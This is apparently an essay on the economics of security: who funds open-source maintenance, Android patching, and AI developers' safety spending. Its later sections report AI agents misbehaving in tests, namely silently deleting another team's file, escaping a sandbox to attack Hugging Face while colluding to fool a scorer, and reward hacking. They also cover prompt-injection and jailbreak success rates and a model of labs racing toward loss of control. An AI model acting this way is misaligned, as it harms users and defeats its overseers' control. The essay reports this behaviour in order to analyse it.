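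In the week after the disclosure, about 200 people sent donations, mostly of $5 or $10, totaling about $9,000. On 24 April, the Linux Foundation's *Newly formed Core Infrastructure Initiative is the industry's collective response* (2014) announced a joint fund with twelve corporate backers, including Google, Microsoft, Intel and Amazon Web Services. Five more companies had joined by the end of May, according to the Linux Foundation (2014), and eWEEK's *Linux Foundation's CII Funds Efforts to Prevent the Next Heartbleed* put the total raised at $5.4 million, which averages a little over $300,000 per company.

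In Varian's model, when security depends on the firms' combined effort, only the firm with the most at stake contributes. But after Heartbleed, seventeen firms paid, several of them direct competitors. The sums were tiny for companies of that size, and each had an obvious reason to be seen helping. The timing fits the model better, because the same companies had relied on OpenSSL for years without funding it properly. They acted 17 days after Heartbleed made the risk visible to their customers.

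OpenSSL (2023) reports that the initiative paid for two full-time developers for three years, plus a security audit, and that the project team always knew this was a stopgap. Corporate sponsors and small donors still help with hardware, but their donations vary too much from year to year for the project to hire anyone.

Since 2020 most of OpenSSL's income has come from support contracts. By 2023 it had just over 70 of them, enough to pay eight people full time. Customers buy technical help, fixes for old versions that the project has otherwise abandoned, and the use of OpenSSL's certificate under FIPS, an American government standard for encryption. Only paying customers get these, and the better security of everyone else's copy is a by-product of selling them. A government purchasing rule also helps create the demand.

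### Log4j and xz

The Core Infrastructure Initiative chose three projects for its first grants, and ACM Queue warned in 2014 that many others were in the same condition as OpenSSL. One of the next to fail was Log4j, a library that Java programs use to record what they are doing. Volunteers at the Apache Software Foundation maintained it.

Log4Shell, a bug disclosed in December 2021 in the logging software Log4j, let an attacker take over a machine by getting a program to record a specially written line of text. In Minecraft, typing the line into the chat was enough. Apache's volunteers released a first fix within days, but many firms didn't know which of their products contained Log4j. The US Cyber Safety Review Board, a panel of officials and industry experts, concluded in 2022 that vulnerable copies might stay in use for a decade or longer.

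Funding again came after the disaster. The Linux Foundation's Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), which started in 2020 and took over from the earlier initiative, published a two-year plan in May 2022 that would cost about $150 million. Companies including Amazon, Google and Microsoft pledged about $30 million of it. In February, Microsoft and Google had also put $5 million into Alpha-Omega, which funds security work at important projects.

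The attack on xz exploited the shortage of labour. Many Linux systems use xz to compress files, and for years Lasse Collin maintained it alone and unpaid. A contributor calling himself Jia Tan sent in useful changes for more than two years while other accounts, probably run by the same attacker, pressed Collin to share control, which he did. In early 2024 Jia Tan added a backdoor, a hidden way in, that could have given the attacker access to a great many servers. Andres Freund, an engineer at Microsoft, found it because logging in to a test machine was taking half a second too long.

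The bugs in OpenSSL and Log4j survived because too few people were checking the code. In xz, the attacker offered maintenance help that nobody else would pay for. An audit in 2022 would have found nothing wrong, because the backdoor was not added until 2024. Paying the maintainer, Lasse Collin, or funding a second trusted maintainer would have made the attacker's offer less tempting. Andres Freund, who discovered the backdoor, was paid by Microsoft to work on a database.

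In 2022 the German government set up the Sovereign Tech Fund, now the Sovereign Tech Agency, which pays people to maintain basic open-source components without waiting for a disaster. It invested more than €23 million in about 60 projects in its first two years. Taxpayers can't opt out, which solves the free-rider problem inside Germany, but other countries benefit without paying, and the agency's funding depends on each year's federal budget.

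These sums are small beside what the software is worth. *The Value of Open Source Software* (Hoffmann, Nagle and Zhou, 2024) estimates that rewriting the most widely used open-source code from scratch would cost $4.15 billion. It puts the cost at $8.8 trillion if each firm that uses the code had to write its own copy. The largest joint grant of 2026, $12.5 million, equals 0.3% of the first figure and about $1.40 for every million dollars of the second. The second comparison overstates the neglect, since the $8.8 trillion counts the same code again for every firm that uses it. Many companies also pay their own staff to work on open-source projects, and no fund's accounts include those wages.

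### What AI developers gave

AI developers became donors in 2026, partly because their models use open-source software, as everyone else's products do. The newer reason was that the models had become very good at finding security flaws in that software.

| Date in 2026 | Who gave | To whom | What |
|---|---|---|---|
| January | Anthropic | Python Software Foundation | $1.5 million over two years |
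| March | Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Google DeepMind, Microsoft, GitHub, AWS | Alpha-Omega and OpenSSF | $12.5 million |
| April | Anthropic | Alpha-Omega, OpenSSF and Apache | $4 million |
| April | Anthropic | Participants in Project Glasswing | Up to $100 million in credits |
| August | Anthropic | Groups securing open-source projects | $35 million in credits |

The Python gift also supports the foundation's general work on the programming language (Willison, 2026). AWS gave $2.5 million of the $12.5 million in March grants. When the Linux Foundation announced those grants, it quoted Greg Kroah-Hartman, a senior developer of the Linux kernel (the core of the operating system), as saying that money alone wouldn't solve the problem AI tools were causing for security teams.

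Project Glasswing gave selected organisations early access to Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model that is unusually good at finding flaws. The Linux Foundation's *Introducing Project Glasswing* lists Apple, Google, Microsoft, Nvidia and JPMorgan Chase among the partners, so some of the $100 million in credits was for large companies that could have paid for their own access. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) describes the August fund, which is also entirely in credits.

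Excluding its share of the March grants, Anthropic gave $5.5 million in cash and up to $135 million in credits for using its own models. The credits cost the company what it spends to run the models, which is less than the list price if it earns a margin. The gifts also advertise a product, because Anthropic sells the same kind of security scanning to business customers. Credits are still useful because recipients may use them to write patches (changes that repair a flaw) as well as to find flaws, but maintainers can't use them for living expenses.

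### What the discoveries cost maintainers

curl is a program for transferring data, with perhaps thirty billion installations according to its founder, Stenberg (2026), in *The pressure*. In September 2025 its seven-person security team was receiving three or four reports a week, as Stenberg wrote in *From suspicion to published curl CVE* (2025), and most of them described no real security problem. In January 2026 Stenberg stopped paying rewards for reported flaws, because so many of the reports were worthless text from AI models, according to Poireault (2026), in *How Coalitions Are Rallying to Secure Open Source for the AI Era*.

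Then the quality of the reports improved, but the workload grew. By May the team was getting more than one a day, according to a post that Willison (2026) quotes. In October about ten a day arrived over a weekend and the days after it, Stenberg wrote in *[Daniel's week] October 24, 2026*. That was about twenty times the rate of a year earlier.

A good vulnerability report takes longer to deal with than a bad one. Somebody has to understand it and decide whether it describes a security flaw or an ordinary bug, which takes hours to days, according to Stenberg's slides *High volume AI vulnerability reports* (2026). Repairing a confirmed flaw is usually quick, so the shortage is of people who know the code well enough to judge the reports.

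In late October a curl maintainer enrolled the project in Anthropic's free scanning service. On 5 November the service sent a single email listing 45 claimed vulnerabilities (one of medium severity, the rest low) and 23 ordinary bugs. At half a day each, the 45 vulnerability reports alone would take one person about a month. In *curl on OSS-Scanner*, Stenberg (2026) doesn't blame Anthropic, since curl had asked for the scan and someone else would probably have found the same flaws. Many of the reports also included a suggested patch, which most senders don't provide.

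Open-source projects generally have no legal duty to repair anything. In *ignore the slop* (2026), Stenberg says the project continues to make repairs because it would lose its good name if it stopped, and because a few maintainers sell support under contracts that promise customers secure releases. As with OpenSSL, private contracts pay for part of a public good.

To limit its workload, the team has also handled flaws of low and medium severity in public since 26 October, so that anyone can help assess and fix them. Stenberg (2026), in *Do minor curl vulnerabilities in the open*, says the flood of reports was the only reason for the change. Attackers can read the public reports too, but over 90% of recent submissions fell below high severity, and the team still handles the most serious flaws in private.

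Other projects have similar trouble. Poireault reports that OpenSSL's security inbox went from about nine messages a month to about 70. Linus Torvalds, who created Linux, called the kernel's private security list "almost entirely unmanageable" in May, because different researchers were running the same AI tools and reporting the same flaws. Researchers can send a duplicate with almost no effort, and the maintainer has to spend time on it, so they have little reason to check whether someone else has already reported the flaw.

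Anthropic (2026) publishes a running count of what its models find. By 2 November they had flagged 37,966 possible flaws in open-source software. Outside security firms had reviewed 6,376 of these and judged 94% to be real. Anthropic had reported 5,087 flaws to 680 projects, but it sent most of those (3,225) to maintainers without an outside review, in some cases because the maintainers preferred it. As far as Anthropic knew, maintainers had patched 629.

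On 22 May, the same count had stood at 1,596 reported and 97 patched (Openwall, 2026). The patched share then doubled from 6% to 12%, while the number of reported flaws without a known patch tripled to 4,458. Maintainers were patching about 100 a month, and at that pace they would need almost four years to clear the list, even if Anthropic sent them nothing new. The estimate is rough, because patches lag behind reports and maintainers may reasonably decide that some flaws aren't worth repairing. Anthropic says its own bottleneck is the human effort of checking the findings (*Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software*, 2026).

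### Paying for people

Some of the newer money pays for labour, including 26 security engineers whom Alpha-Omega funds to work inside 11 open-source communities, such as those behind Rust, PHP and the Linux kernel. Alpha-Omega's *SEIRs* estimates from surveys that the engineers will together check or repair about 7,300 findings in six months, or roughly eleven each per week. With their help, the volunteers behind Drupal, software for running websites, published 256 security advisories between June and October, more than in the previous 30 months combined. But the engineers' contracts last six months. Alpha-Omega has renewed them once, and if it stops renewing them, the volunteers will still have the workload.

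In June, nineteen organisations, including AWS, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Microsoft, Nvidia and JPMorgan Chase, launched Akrites, a joint team that collects reports, removes duplicates and works on repairs. Every participant promises engineers or money in the group's letter, *We All Depend on Open Source. We Will Defend It Together*, but the letter gives no amounts. Akrites will also act as "maintainer of last resort" for important packages that nobody looks after. This is close to the greatest-effort case, since one good repair at the source serves every user.

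Other efforts are closer to what a firm sells. Athena, a coalition of about two dozen companies led by the security firm Chainguard, had written more than 2,000 patches for 500 projects by late June, according to SC Media's *New coalition aims to streamline open source bug fixes* (2026). Chainguard sells hardened open-source software, and Athena rebuilds the affected software in hardened form before the flaw is announced. IBM and its subsidiary Red Hat started the $5 billion Project Lightwell to look after the versions of open-source software that Red Hat's business customers run. That is hundreds of times the March grant, which fits the theory well, since firms spend most freely where their paying customers benefit.

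The efforts of 2026 differ from those of 2014 and 2022 in that AI developers and their partners began paying before any single attack on the scale of Log4Shell had forced them to. A model that finds thousands of flaws makes the danger visible even if no one has exploited them. The donors may also have been anticipating new legal duties, such as the EU Cyber Resilience Act's reporting rules, which TNW (2026) notes were due to start on 11 September. Funding still falls short of what the work requires. Alpha-Omega's *Handling Your First GHSA* reports that the world's main catalogue of software flaws had gained 88,601 entries by 29 October, 125% more than by the same date in 2025, and that the people handling those in open-source projects are mostly unpaid volunteers.

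### How a patch reaches an Android phone

Android has always had a rich sponsor. Google earns money when people search, watch advertisements or buy apps on their phones, so a cheap and popular operating system increases demand for nearly everything it sells. But for years most Android phones had known security holes, because Google couldn't install the patches it wrote.

Google shares each Android security patch with phone makers about a month before publishing it. If the flaw is in the software that controls a particular chip, a chip maker such as Qualcomm or MediaTek has to supply the fix. The phone maker then merges the patch into its modified version of Android and tests it on each model. In some countries, the mobile carrier tests it again before approving its release. Finally, the phone's owner has to install it.

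The phone maker does most of this work but gains the least from it, because it earned its margin when it sold the phone. Each later update takes engineers' time and makes the customer less likely to need a new phone. Google keeps earning as long as the phone is in use, but under this arrangement it paid only for the first step.

In *Security Metrics for the Android Ecosystem*, Cambridge researchers Thomas, Beresford and Rice (2015) used data from 20,400 phones whose owners had installed a research app to check for 11 critical flaws that were already public. On average over the study period, 87.7% of the phones were vulnerable to at least one of these flaws. A typical phone got 1.26 updates a year.

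They also scored each manufacturer out of ten:

4f + 3u + 3 × 2/(1 + eᵐ)

Here f is the share of a manufacturer's phones with no known critical flaw, u is the share running the latest version of Android, and m is the average number of flaws the manufacturer hasn't fixed on any of its phones. A manufacturer with half its phones free of known critical flaws, a fifth running the latest version, and one flaw it has never fixed on any phone would score 4.2. Android as a whole scored 2.9, Google's Nexus phones scored 5.2, and LG, the best of the other manufacturers, scored 4.0.

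The Nexus result fits Economides and Lehr's finding that putting the whole chain under one owner helps, but only partly, since even Google scored barely half the available marks. The Cambridge researchers compared the market to one for used cars, where the seller knows which cars are bad and the buyer doesn't. Similarly, customers couldn't tell which phones would still be getting patches in two years.

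In 2018 the US Federal Trade Commission published *Mobile Security Updates*, a report based on information it had ordered eight companies, including Apple, Google and Samsung, to provide. Security support varied widely between phones, and companies seldom decided in advance how long it would last. Many companies kept poor records of how long updates took and how many owners installed them. The Commission recommended that manufacturers adopt and announce minimum support periods, but it didn't require them to.

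A phone could be missing security patches even when its software was listed as up to date. The same year, Karsten Nohl and Jakob Lell of the German firm Security Research Labs checked phones for patches that the makers said they had installed. Phones from Google, Sony and Samsung were missing at most one on average, while those from TCL and ZTE were missing more than four. Phones with MediaTek chips, common in cheaper models, were missing nearly ten. Sellers can save money by skipping patches that buyers can't check.

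### How Google and the EU shortened the chain

Google began publishing monthly patches in August 2015, shortly after researchers announced Stagefright, a set of flaws that let an attacker break into a phone by sending it a video message. Google then worked to make patches depend less on phone and chip makers. It already updated some functions through its own app, Google Play services, without asking the phone maker. In 2017, Project Treble separated the main part of Android from the code for each chip, so that a phone maker could update Android without waiting for new chip code. From 2019, Project Mainline let Google deliver fixes for parts of the operating system through its app store.

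Google also changed its contracts with phone makers. In October 2018 The Verge reported that, for models with more than 100,000 users, Google was requiring at least four security updates in the first year and continued updates in the second. Manufacturers also had to fix flaws within 90 days. Google could insist on this because phone makers need its permission to include the Play Store, and most customers outside China won't buy an Android phone without the store. Farrell and Katz describe the owner of a scarce layer using that kind of power to squeeze its suppliers' profits, but here Google used it to make phone makers spend more on quality.

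Two years is still much shorter than the life of many phones. Since June 2025, an EU regulation on the design of phones and tablets has required manufacturers to offer free updates for at least five years after they stop selling a model. Security updates must reach owners within four months of the underlying code's release. The manufacturer pays for the updates and presumably recovers some of the cost in the price of the phone, so the buyer pays for security in advance and has it before anything goes wrong.

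Google promised seven years of updates for its Pixel 8 phones in October 2023, and Samsung matched the promise for its best phones a few months later. The EU had adopted its rule that summer, so competition may not be the only reason for these promises. But seven years is more than the rule requires, at least for phones that don't stay on sale long. Buyers can compare phones by years of updates, as they do by screen size, so manufacturers could compete on that number once they began to advertise it. The promises started with expensive phones, which have more profit margin to pay for the updates.

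### Why a model is harder to repair

The fix for Heartbleed was a few lines of code that made OpenSSL check the length of a request before answering, and anyone could read, test and install it. If a model mistakes the signs of a blood clot for a strain, its developer can't correct the error by changing a few lines, because the behaviour depends on billions of parameters at once. Instead, the developer usually collects examples of the right answer, trains the model on them and then retests everything else, since a model trained to catch clots may start sending people with ordinary strains to hospital.

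Outsiders can contribute much less to the safety of an open-weight model than to the security of open-source software. If two strangers fix different bugs in curl, the project can merge both fixes. But when two application firms fine-tune the same open-weight model, they end up with two different models. They can average the parameters or publish adapters (small sets of extra parameters that others can attach to the model), but nobody can be sure how a combination will behave without testing it again. Outsiders also rarely have the original training data, and volunteers can contribute their time more easily than a few thousand chips.

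Training examples and test questions can be combined like code, because adding to a shared collection of emergency calls wouldn't undo earlier contributions. A fund modelled on Alpha-Omega could pay for such a collection, but somebody would still have to pay to train a model on it.

Delivering a repaired model is also harder. A software patch may be a few kilobytes, while a repaired version of Meta's Muse Spark Open would be a download of more than 800 gigabytes at one byte per parameter. An application firm that had fine-tuned the old version would then have to fine-tune the new one and test its product again, just as phone makers had to rebuild their altered versions of Android. Treble helped by separating Google's code from everyone else's. A fine-tuned model has no such separation, and an adapter made for the old parameters may not work properly with the new ones.

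The developer of an open-weight model also lacks Google's power over phone makers, because it has no Play Store to withhold from a host that keeps running the old version. A closed developer controls the running copy, so its position is more like Google's with Google Play services.

These difficulties concern the model's parameters, but an AI product also contains a lot of ordinary software, such as the program that runs the model on a host's chips, the filter around it and the link to the clinic's diary. Outsiders can repair the open-source parts of that software the way they repair curl, if somebody pays for their time.

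## What model developers gain and lose by spending on safety

Outsiders can do little to repair a model's parameters, so most of the work of making a model safe falls to the firm that trained it. A closed developer's paying customers can leave if they are unhappy with the model, but a firm that gives its weights away may never hear from most of the people who use them.

### What a closed developer gets for its money

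The most direct return on safety work is a product that fails less often. The start-up Gray Swan tests AI agents, which are models that carry out tasks by themselves, and publishes the results in its *Frontier Hazard Tracker*. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes one of these tests, in which an agent had to free up space in storage that several teams shared. The agent deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using and finished without reporting it. A business that lost files this way might well change supplier, so developers have a commercial reason to train their models not to do this.

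Some failures embarrass the developer directly. In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test escaped from their isolated environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Faisal reports that about 1,200 of the agents had been exchanging messages about how to fool the test's automatic scorer. Hugging Face disclosed the attack five days before OpenAI confirmed its involvement.

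Safeguards can also let a developer sell a model it would otherwise have to hold back. GPT-6 Astra was the first OpenAI model to reach the "Critical" level of hacking ability under the company's own rules, meaning it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human guidance. OpenAI says it responded by strengthening its protections against misuse and isolating the model more strictly inside the company before releasing it widely. By contrast, Anthropic had limited Claude Mythos Preview to selected partners in April. Sales from a wide release can pay for a lot of safety work, provided the developer would have held the model back without that work.

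A record of careful testing may also help with governments. In September 2026, Nvidia and five AI developers, including OpenAI and Anthropic, joined a White House accord that commits them to safety controls and audits. A company that already runs most of the tests has less to change. But according to Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, the accord sets no penalties, so a signatory with a poor record risks little more than embarrassment.

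A developer that neglects safety can lose researchers as well as customers. In 2023 OpenAI promised a fifth of the computing power it had secured by then to a team researching how to control AI that is smarter than people. Fortune reported a year later that the team had never received that share. Jan Leike, who co-led the team, resigned in May 2024, complained publicly that safety had taken a back seat to products, and joined Anthropic the same month. One resignation doesn't show that safety spending attracts enough researchers to justify its cost, but losing the head of a research team to a rival does hurt a developer.

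It's hard to tell whether customers pay extra for safety. OpenAI and Anthropic models took the first seven places in Gray Swan's test of whether agents cheat, and both companies can charge a premium for their best models. But those models are also among the most capable, so customers may be paying for ability alone. Separating the two would require comparing equally capable models that differ only in safety, and nobody seems to have published such a comparison. In Mozilla's survey, developers who gave up on open models mostly blamed the work of running them, which suggests that safety wasn't why they went back to closed ones.

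Some precautions, such as keeping usage records to spot misuse, may even lose customers. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, lists "data retention issues" with Claude Fable among the reasons Anthropic's growth slowed in the third quarter.

### Revenue, losses and an unknown safety budget

Anthropic took in $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026 and spent $17.5 billion, according to *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026). Its operating loss was $567 million, after a profit of $974 million the quarter before. The costs included a $2 billion non-cash charge for matching employees' charitable donations. Anthropic's adjusted margin, which excludes that charge and stock-based pay, was 15%, down from 19%.

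Price competition has already cost Anthropic a noticeable part of that margin. Price cuts on new models and contract discounts reduced its revenue by about $600 million between the second and third quarters. Without those cuts and discounts, its adjusted profit of about $2.6 billion would have been almost a quarter higher, if customers had bought just as much.

OpenAI's third-quarter revenue was about $10 billion and its adjusted operating loss was $10.9 billion, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen* (2026). It spends roughly two dollars for every dollar it earns, so investors pay for about half of what it does, presumably including its safety work.

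For now, how much either company can spend on safety depends more on whether investors expect large profits later than on this quarter's margin. Nolan reports that Anthropic had $146.6 billion in cash, short-term investments and available credit. If frontier models became a commodity, investors would stop expecting large profits long before the companies ran out of cash.

Computing power may limit safety research sooner than money does. The same chips can serve customers, train a stronger model or run safety experiments. Anthropic blamed its operating loss mainly on chips it had rented at short notice, which cost far more than those under long contracts. While chips are so scarce, Anthropic could sell any chip time it uses for safety experiments. It has also committed to about $895 billion of future spending, mostly on computing and infrastructure. If prices fell, it would still owe that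 money and would have to look for savings elsewhere, such as in research staff.

Nobody outside these companies can say how much they spend on safety. Nolan's account of Anthropic's costs contains no figure for it, and there seems to be no public figure for OpenAI or Google either. In a model of the industry, Gan assumed that 5% of each developer's computing power goes to safety. Even an honest figure would depend on what the company counted as safety. Training an agent not to delete other people's files makes it safer, but the developer would probably do that anyway to sell it.

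Without a published safety budget, outsiders have to judge a developer by its promises. A promise to stop selling or training a model costs more to keep as the company grows, because it has more sales to lose. techtrenches.dev's *Anthropic Kept Every Promise It Could Afford* notes that Anthropic had a binding safety commitment when investors valued it at $4 billion and at $183 billion, but removed it at $380 billion. The article doesn't claim that the valuation caused the change, and the timing alone can't show that it did.

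Anthropic's legal form gives its directors some room to spend on safety that customers won't pay for. Its *Form S-1* (2026), the document a company files before selling shares to the public, states that the company must balance its stockholders' financial interests against the interests of people its conduct affects and the responsible development of AI. A trust whose members have no financial stake can elect most of the board. But none of this sets a minimum safety budget, and Mowshowitz points out that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust. Mowshowitz also thinks Anthropic used the filing to play down both the danger of AI and its own willingness to make real sacrifices for safety.

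### Developers that give their weights away

Open-weight developers make money in different ways. Alibaba also sells cloud computing and Nvidia also sells chips, both of which complement their models. Moonshot and Zhipu (Z.ai) mainly sell access to their own models, so they compete with every host that downloads those models. DeepSeek grew out of a Chinese hedge fund, High-Flyer, which could pay for research that earned nothing, and Zhipu has taken money from several Chinese cities' investment funds.

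The argument about complements implies that Alibaba should have more reason to pay for safety than Moonshot or Zhipu, because a bad reputation for its models could hurt its cloud sales. The Future of Life Institute (2025), a non-profit that compares AI companies' safety practices, collected scores that offer some support for this. The scores are from a Stanford benchmark of how well models handle risky requests, with a maximum score of 1. The results date from November 2025, so all the models are now old.

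| Developer | Model tested | Weights | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPT-5 | Closed | 0.93 |
| Anthropic | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Closed | 0.90 |
| Alibaba | Qwen3 235B | Open | 0.79 |
| Google | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Closed | 0.74 |
| Meta | Llama 4 Maverick | Open | 0.71 |
| Zhipu | GLM-4.5-Air | Open | 0.55 |
| DeepSeek | R1 | Open | 0.48 |
| xAI | Grok-4 | Closed | 0.40 |

The closed models averaged 0.74 and the open ones 0.63, but the gap between OpenAI and xAI, both closed, was almost five times as large. Among the four open models, the two from companies with another large business, Alibaba and Meta, scored highest. Four open models are too few to prove anything about business models, and Alibaba and Meta are also much larger than the other two companies and may simply have had more staff.

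A buyer, such as a clinic, that tried only a few obviously dangerous requests before choosing a model would have missed most of these differences. The Future of Life Institute lists scores from a second set of tests from the same month. On SimpleSafetyTests, which consists of plainly dangerous requests, DeepSeek's R1 scored 0.98 and GPT-5 scored 1.00. On the harder HarmBench, R1 scored 0.47 and GPT-5 scored 0.98.

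The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation found a similar gap in September 2025. When testers used a common jailbreak, a prompt written to get around a model's safeguards, DeepSeek's R1-0528 complied with 94% of openly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models tested. An American agency has an interest in that result, but the result agrees with the HarmBench scores. The gap doesn't seem to have put off buyers who shop by price, since DeepSeek overtook Google on OpenRouter less than a year later with newer models.

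DeepSeek's own tests show why an open-weight developer may focus on safety measures that don't protect people who run its model elsewhere. In its 2025 *Nature* paper on R1, DeepSeek rated the model's built-in safety as moderate, roughly level with an older OpenAI model, and as much better with a separate system that filters risky conversations. The filter protects people who use DeepSeek's own service, and protects DeepSeek from Chinese regulators. The downloadable model doesn't include it, so people who run R1 themselves have to build their own filter if they want one.

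OpenAI publishes a long safety document with each major release, for closed models such as GPT-6 Astra and open ones such as gpt-oss-120b. The company sells closed models to the same businesses that might download the open one, so a scandal about either could cost it money. A firm such as Moonshot has less revenue at risk and less money for tests. In a TechCrunch report that InternetUA translated in December 2026, Gray Swan co-founder Zico Kolter said that anyone who hosts an open model for their own staff wants to know that it behaves reasonably by default. Most public safety data still comes from the developers, so those hosts depend on what the developers chose to measure.

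### Which models cheat

Gray Swan's tracker, which opened in December 2026, is one attempt to give buyers independent figures. One of its 17 benchmarks measures reward hacking, where an agent fools the scoring system or crosses a forbidden boundary instead of doing its job. Gray Swan ran 20 models through 25 scenarios and averaged how often each cheated.

| Model | Developer | Weights | Runs with cheating |
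|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | Closed | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | OpenAI | Closed | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 and Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | Closed | 4.1% each |
| Gemini 4 models | Google | Closed | 8.0% to 19.5% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Anthropic | Closed | 14.1% |
| Four open-weight models | Various | Open | 16.6% to 44.1% |
| Grok 4.7 | SpaceXAI | Closed | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google | Closed | 62.8% |

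Whether a model is open explains some of the spread in results. No open model came near the top, but the two worst models are closed, and the best open model cheated less often than at least two of Google's newest. Price explains less of the spread. OpenAI's mid-priced Sol did almost as well as the company's flagship, although the model from Flash, Google's cheaper line, did worst of all.

The developer is the best single guide to how often a model cheats, but models from the same developer can differ widely. Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash cheated almost eight times as often as its Gemini 4 Neon, so a buyer who relied on the brand could have badly misjudged the model. Much of that gap may come from age, since Anthropic's Opus 5 also cheated more than three times as often as its successor. A sample of only 20 models is too small to cleanly separate the effects of developer, size and release date.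 But the results are consistent with the economics of fixed costs, because a company that has already paid to learn how to train out cheating can use the method on its cheaper models at relatively little extra cost.

These figures are rough. The confidence interval for Opus 5.5 runs from 1.2% to 7.8%, so its exact rank among the leaders means little. Gray Swan funds its own public tests and has a written policy on conflicts of interest, but it also sells private tests to AI developers. Kolter joined OpenAI's board in 2024, which is a possible conflict of interest when OpenAI ranks first. Gray Swan keeps the scenarios private so they stay out of training data, which means outsiders can't easily check them.

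The ranking also depends on the danger. In a prompt injection, an attacker hides instructions in something the model reads, such as an email. By TechCrunch's figures, Google's Gemini 4 Argon was the most resistant, with a 2.3% chance that at least one of 15 different attacks would succeed. The chance was 64.7% for Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro and 94.3% for Nvidia's open-weight Nemotron 3.5 Super VL, which did worst. If each attack had the same independent chance, 94.3% would mean that about one in six succeeds. Nvidia is one of the richest companies in the world and gains from every model that runs on its chips, so owning a profitable complement was evidently not enough to make this model safe. However, Nvidia is working with Gray Swan on 12 new safety benchmarks that any developer can benefit from.

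### Why more rivals can mean more speed

Developers also compete to reach the next level of ability first, and most of the danger from going too fast falls on other people. Armstrong and colleagues (2016) showed that a large enough reward for arriving first can lead developers to neglect safety. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues (2026) found that when a fixed pool of resources is split among more firms, a larger share goes towards speed.

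Gan tries to measure how strong this effect could be. Gan's model covers a "takeoff period", which starts when AI can automate machine learning engineering and ends when it surpasses human experts in every field. Each lab decides how much of its computing power to use to make its models more capable. Going slower gives safety research more time before each dangerous step. A catastrophe at one lab destroys every lab's future profits.

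A lab accepts another month of delay only if the month reduces the danger by more than a certain amount, which Gan calls its hurdle:

N × r + κ × (N − 1) × π

N is the number of labs, and r is the monthly rate at which they discount later profits. π is the share of the labs' combined potential earnings that comes from the prize for commercial leadership, and κ measures how much each month's head start improves a lab's chance of winning that prize. With three labs, Gan sets r at 0.25%, κ at 0.075 and π at 0.5. A lab bears only a third of the danger it adds, so it needs three times as much safety in return for waiting, which makes the first term 0.75%. The risk of losing the prize adds 7.5 percentage points, bringing the required return to about 8.3% a month. A rule that bound every lab would require a return of only 0.25%, because no lab would lose ground by waiting.

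| Situation | Hurdle per month | Computing power spent on capability | Length of takeoff | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two labs racing | 5.0% | 11% | 28 months | 53% |
| Three labs racing | 8.3% | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Four labs racing | 10.6% | 95% | 15 months | 81% |
| Three labs, speed doesn't affect the prize | 0.75% | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| A common rule for all labs | 0.25% | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |

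The 75% is an assumption that Gan takes from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and it isn't an estimate of the real risk. Gan also chose κ so that three labs would race at the speed in that scenario. The direction of the results is therefore more informative than their size, but the direction can also change. If each new lab brings its own danger instead of dividing up a fixed total, labs may slow down slightly as a fourth or fifth joins. The total danger still rises in all the cases Gan calculated, because there are more labs.

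Spending more on safety helps in this model, but the labs lose part of the gain by speeding up. If safety research became 25% more productive and no lab changed speed, the chance of catastrophe would fall from 75% to 63%. Racing labs respond by putting more into capability, so the chance falls only to 66%. Gan expects the same problem with the White House accord, since its audits may make labs more careful but don't limit their speed.

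Anthropic's statements to investors fit this account. Mowshowitz interprets its filing to mean that Anthropic will slow down only if the whole industry does, and that it will lose to its rivals unless it can get AI to do AI research. If Anthropic expected customers to reward it for going slower, it wouldn't need its rivals to slow down too.

Commodity models could weaken the race, even while they leave less money for safety. If free models catch up within months and customers can easily switch, being first is worth less. When Gan halves κ, the share of computing power spent on capability falls from 50% to 8%, and the chance of catastrophe falls from 75% to 49%. If every lab published its capability findings at once, nobody could get ahead, and the labs would slow to the pace of the common rule. Open-weight releases fall well short of that, because they come late and leave out much of the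 research. In Gan's model, a catastrophe means that developers lose control of their own AI. It leaves out the misuse of downloaded AI, a danger that open weights make worse.

### Whether concentration or competition makes models safer

Gan's table seems to support having very few developers, since two labs race less than three and a single owner of every lab would have no rivals. A few large sellers could also keep prices above cost and spend the profit on safety, as Vipra and Korinek suggested. But profit makes safety spending possible without guaranteeing it. Google has far more money than Anthropic or OpenAI, yet one of its models came last in Gray Swan's cheating test. Even the common rule in Gan's model counts only the developers' own losses, so a single owner would still ignore most of the harm to everyone else.

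The case for competition is that customers can leave a careless developer only if they can switch to another. In Tsoy's model, rivalry leads application firms to spend more on safety because accidents raise their costs. Kolter hopes that the tracker will start a "race to the top" on safety as well as ability. Gan's model can't be used to test this hope because it leaves customers' payments out of the labs' decisions. The labs in the model therefore gain nothing from a reputation for safety, which helps explain why they race.

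Anthropic has long argued that a careful company at the frontier can push its rivals to copy its practices. The blog post *Two Anthropics* objects that rivals have to choose to copy, and have less reason to once the careful company is a serious competitor. This objection is too pessimistic where customers can see the difference. If businesses start choosing agents by how often the agents cheat, Google will want to match OpenAI's 0.8% cheating rate to compete for those customers, regardless of its opinion of OpenAI.

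Competition does most to reduce faults that hurt the buyer, while models of a race between developers are about harm that falls mostly on others. The same work can sometimes reduce both. Anthropic found in August 2026 that models which learned to cheat in training later misbehaved in more serious ways, so a developer that pleases customers by stopping its agents from cheating may also make those agents less likely to escape its control.

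Safeguards against biological weapons are unrelated to what most customers want. In Gray Swan's test of these safeguards, a single attempt to get around them succeeded 2.9% of the time with GPT-6.2 Astra and 6.2% with Gemini 4 Neon. A company choosing an agent to write its software has no commercial reason to prefer the model with the lower rate.

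## What chip makers, clouds, application firms and insurers pay for

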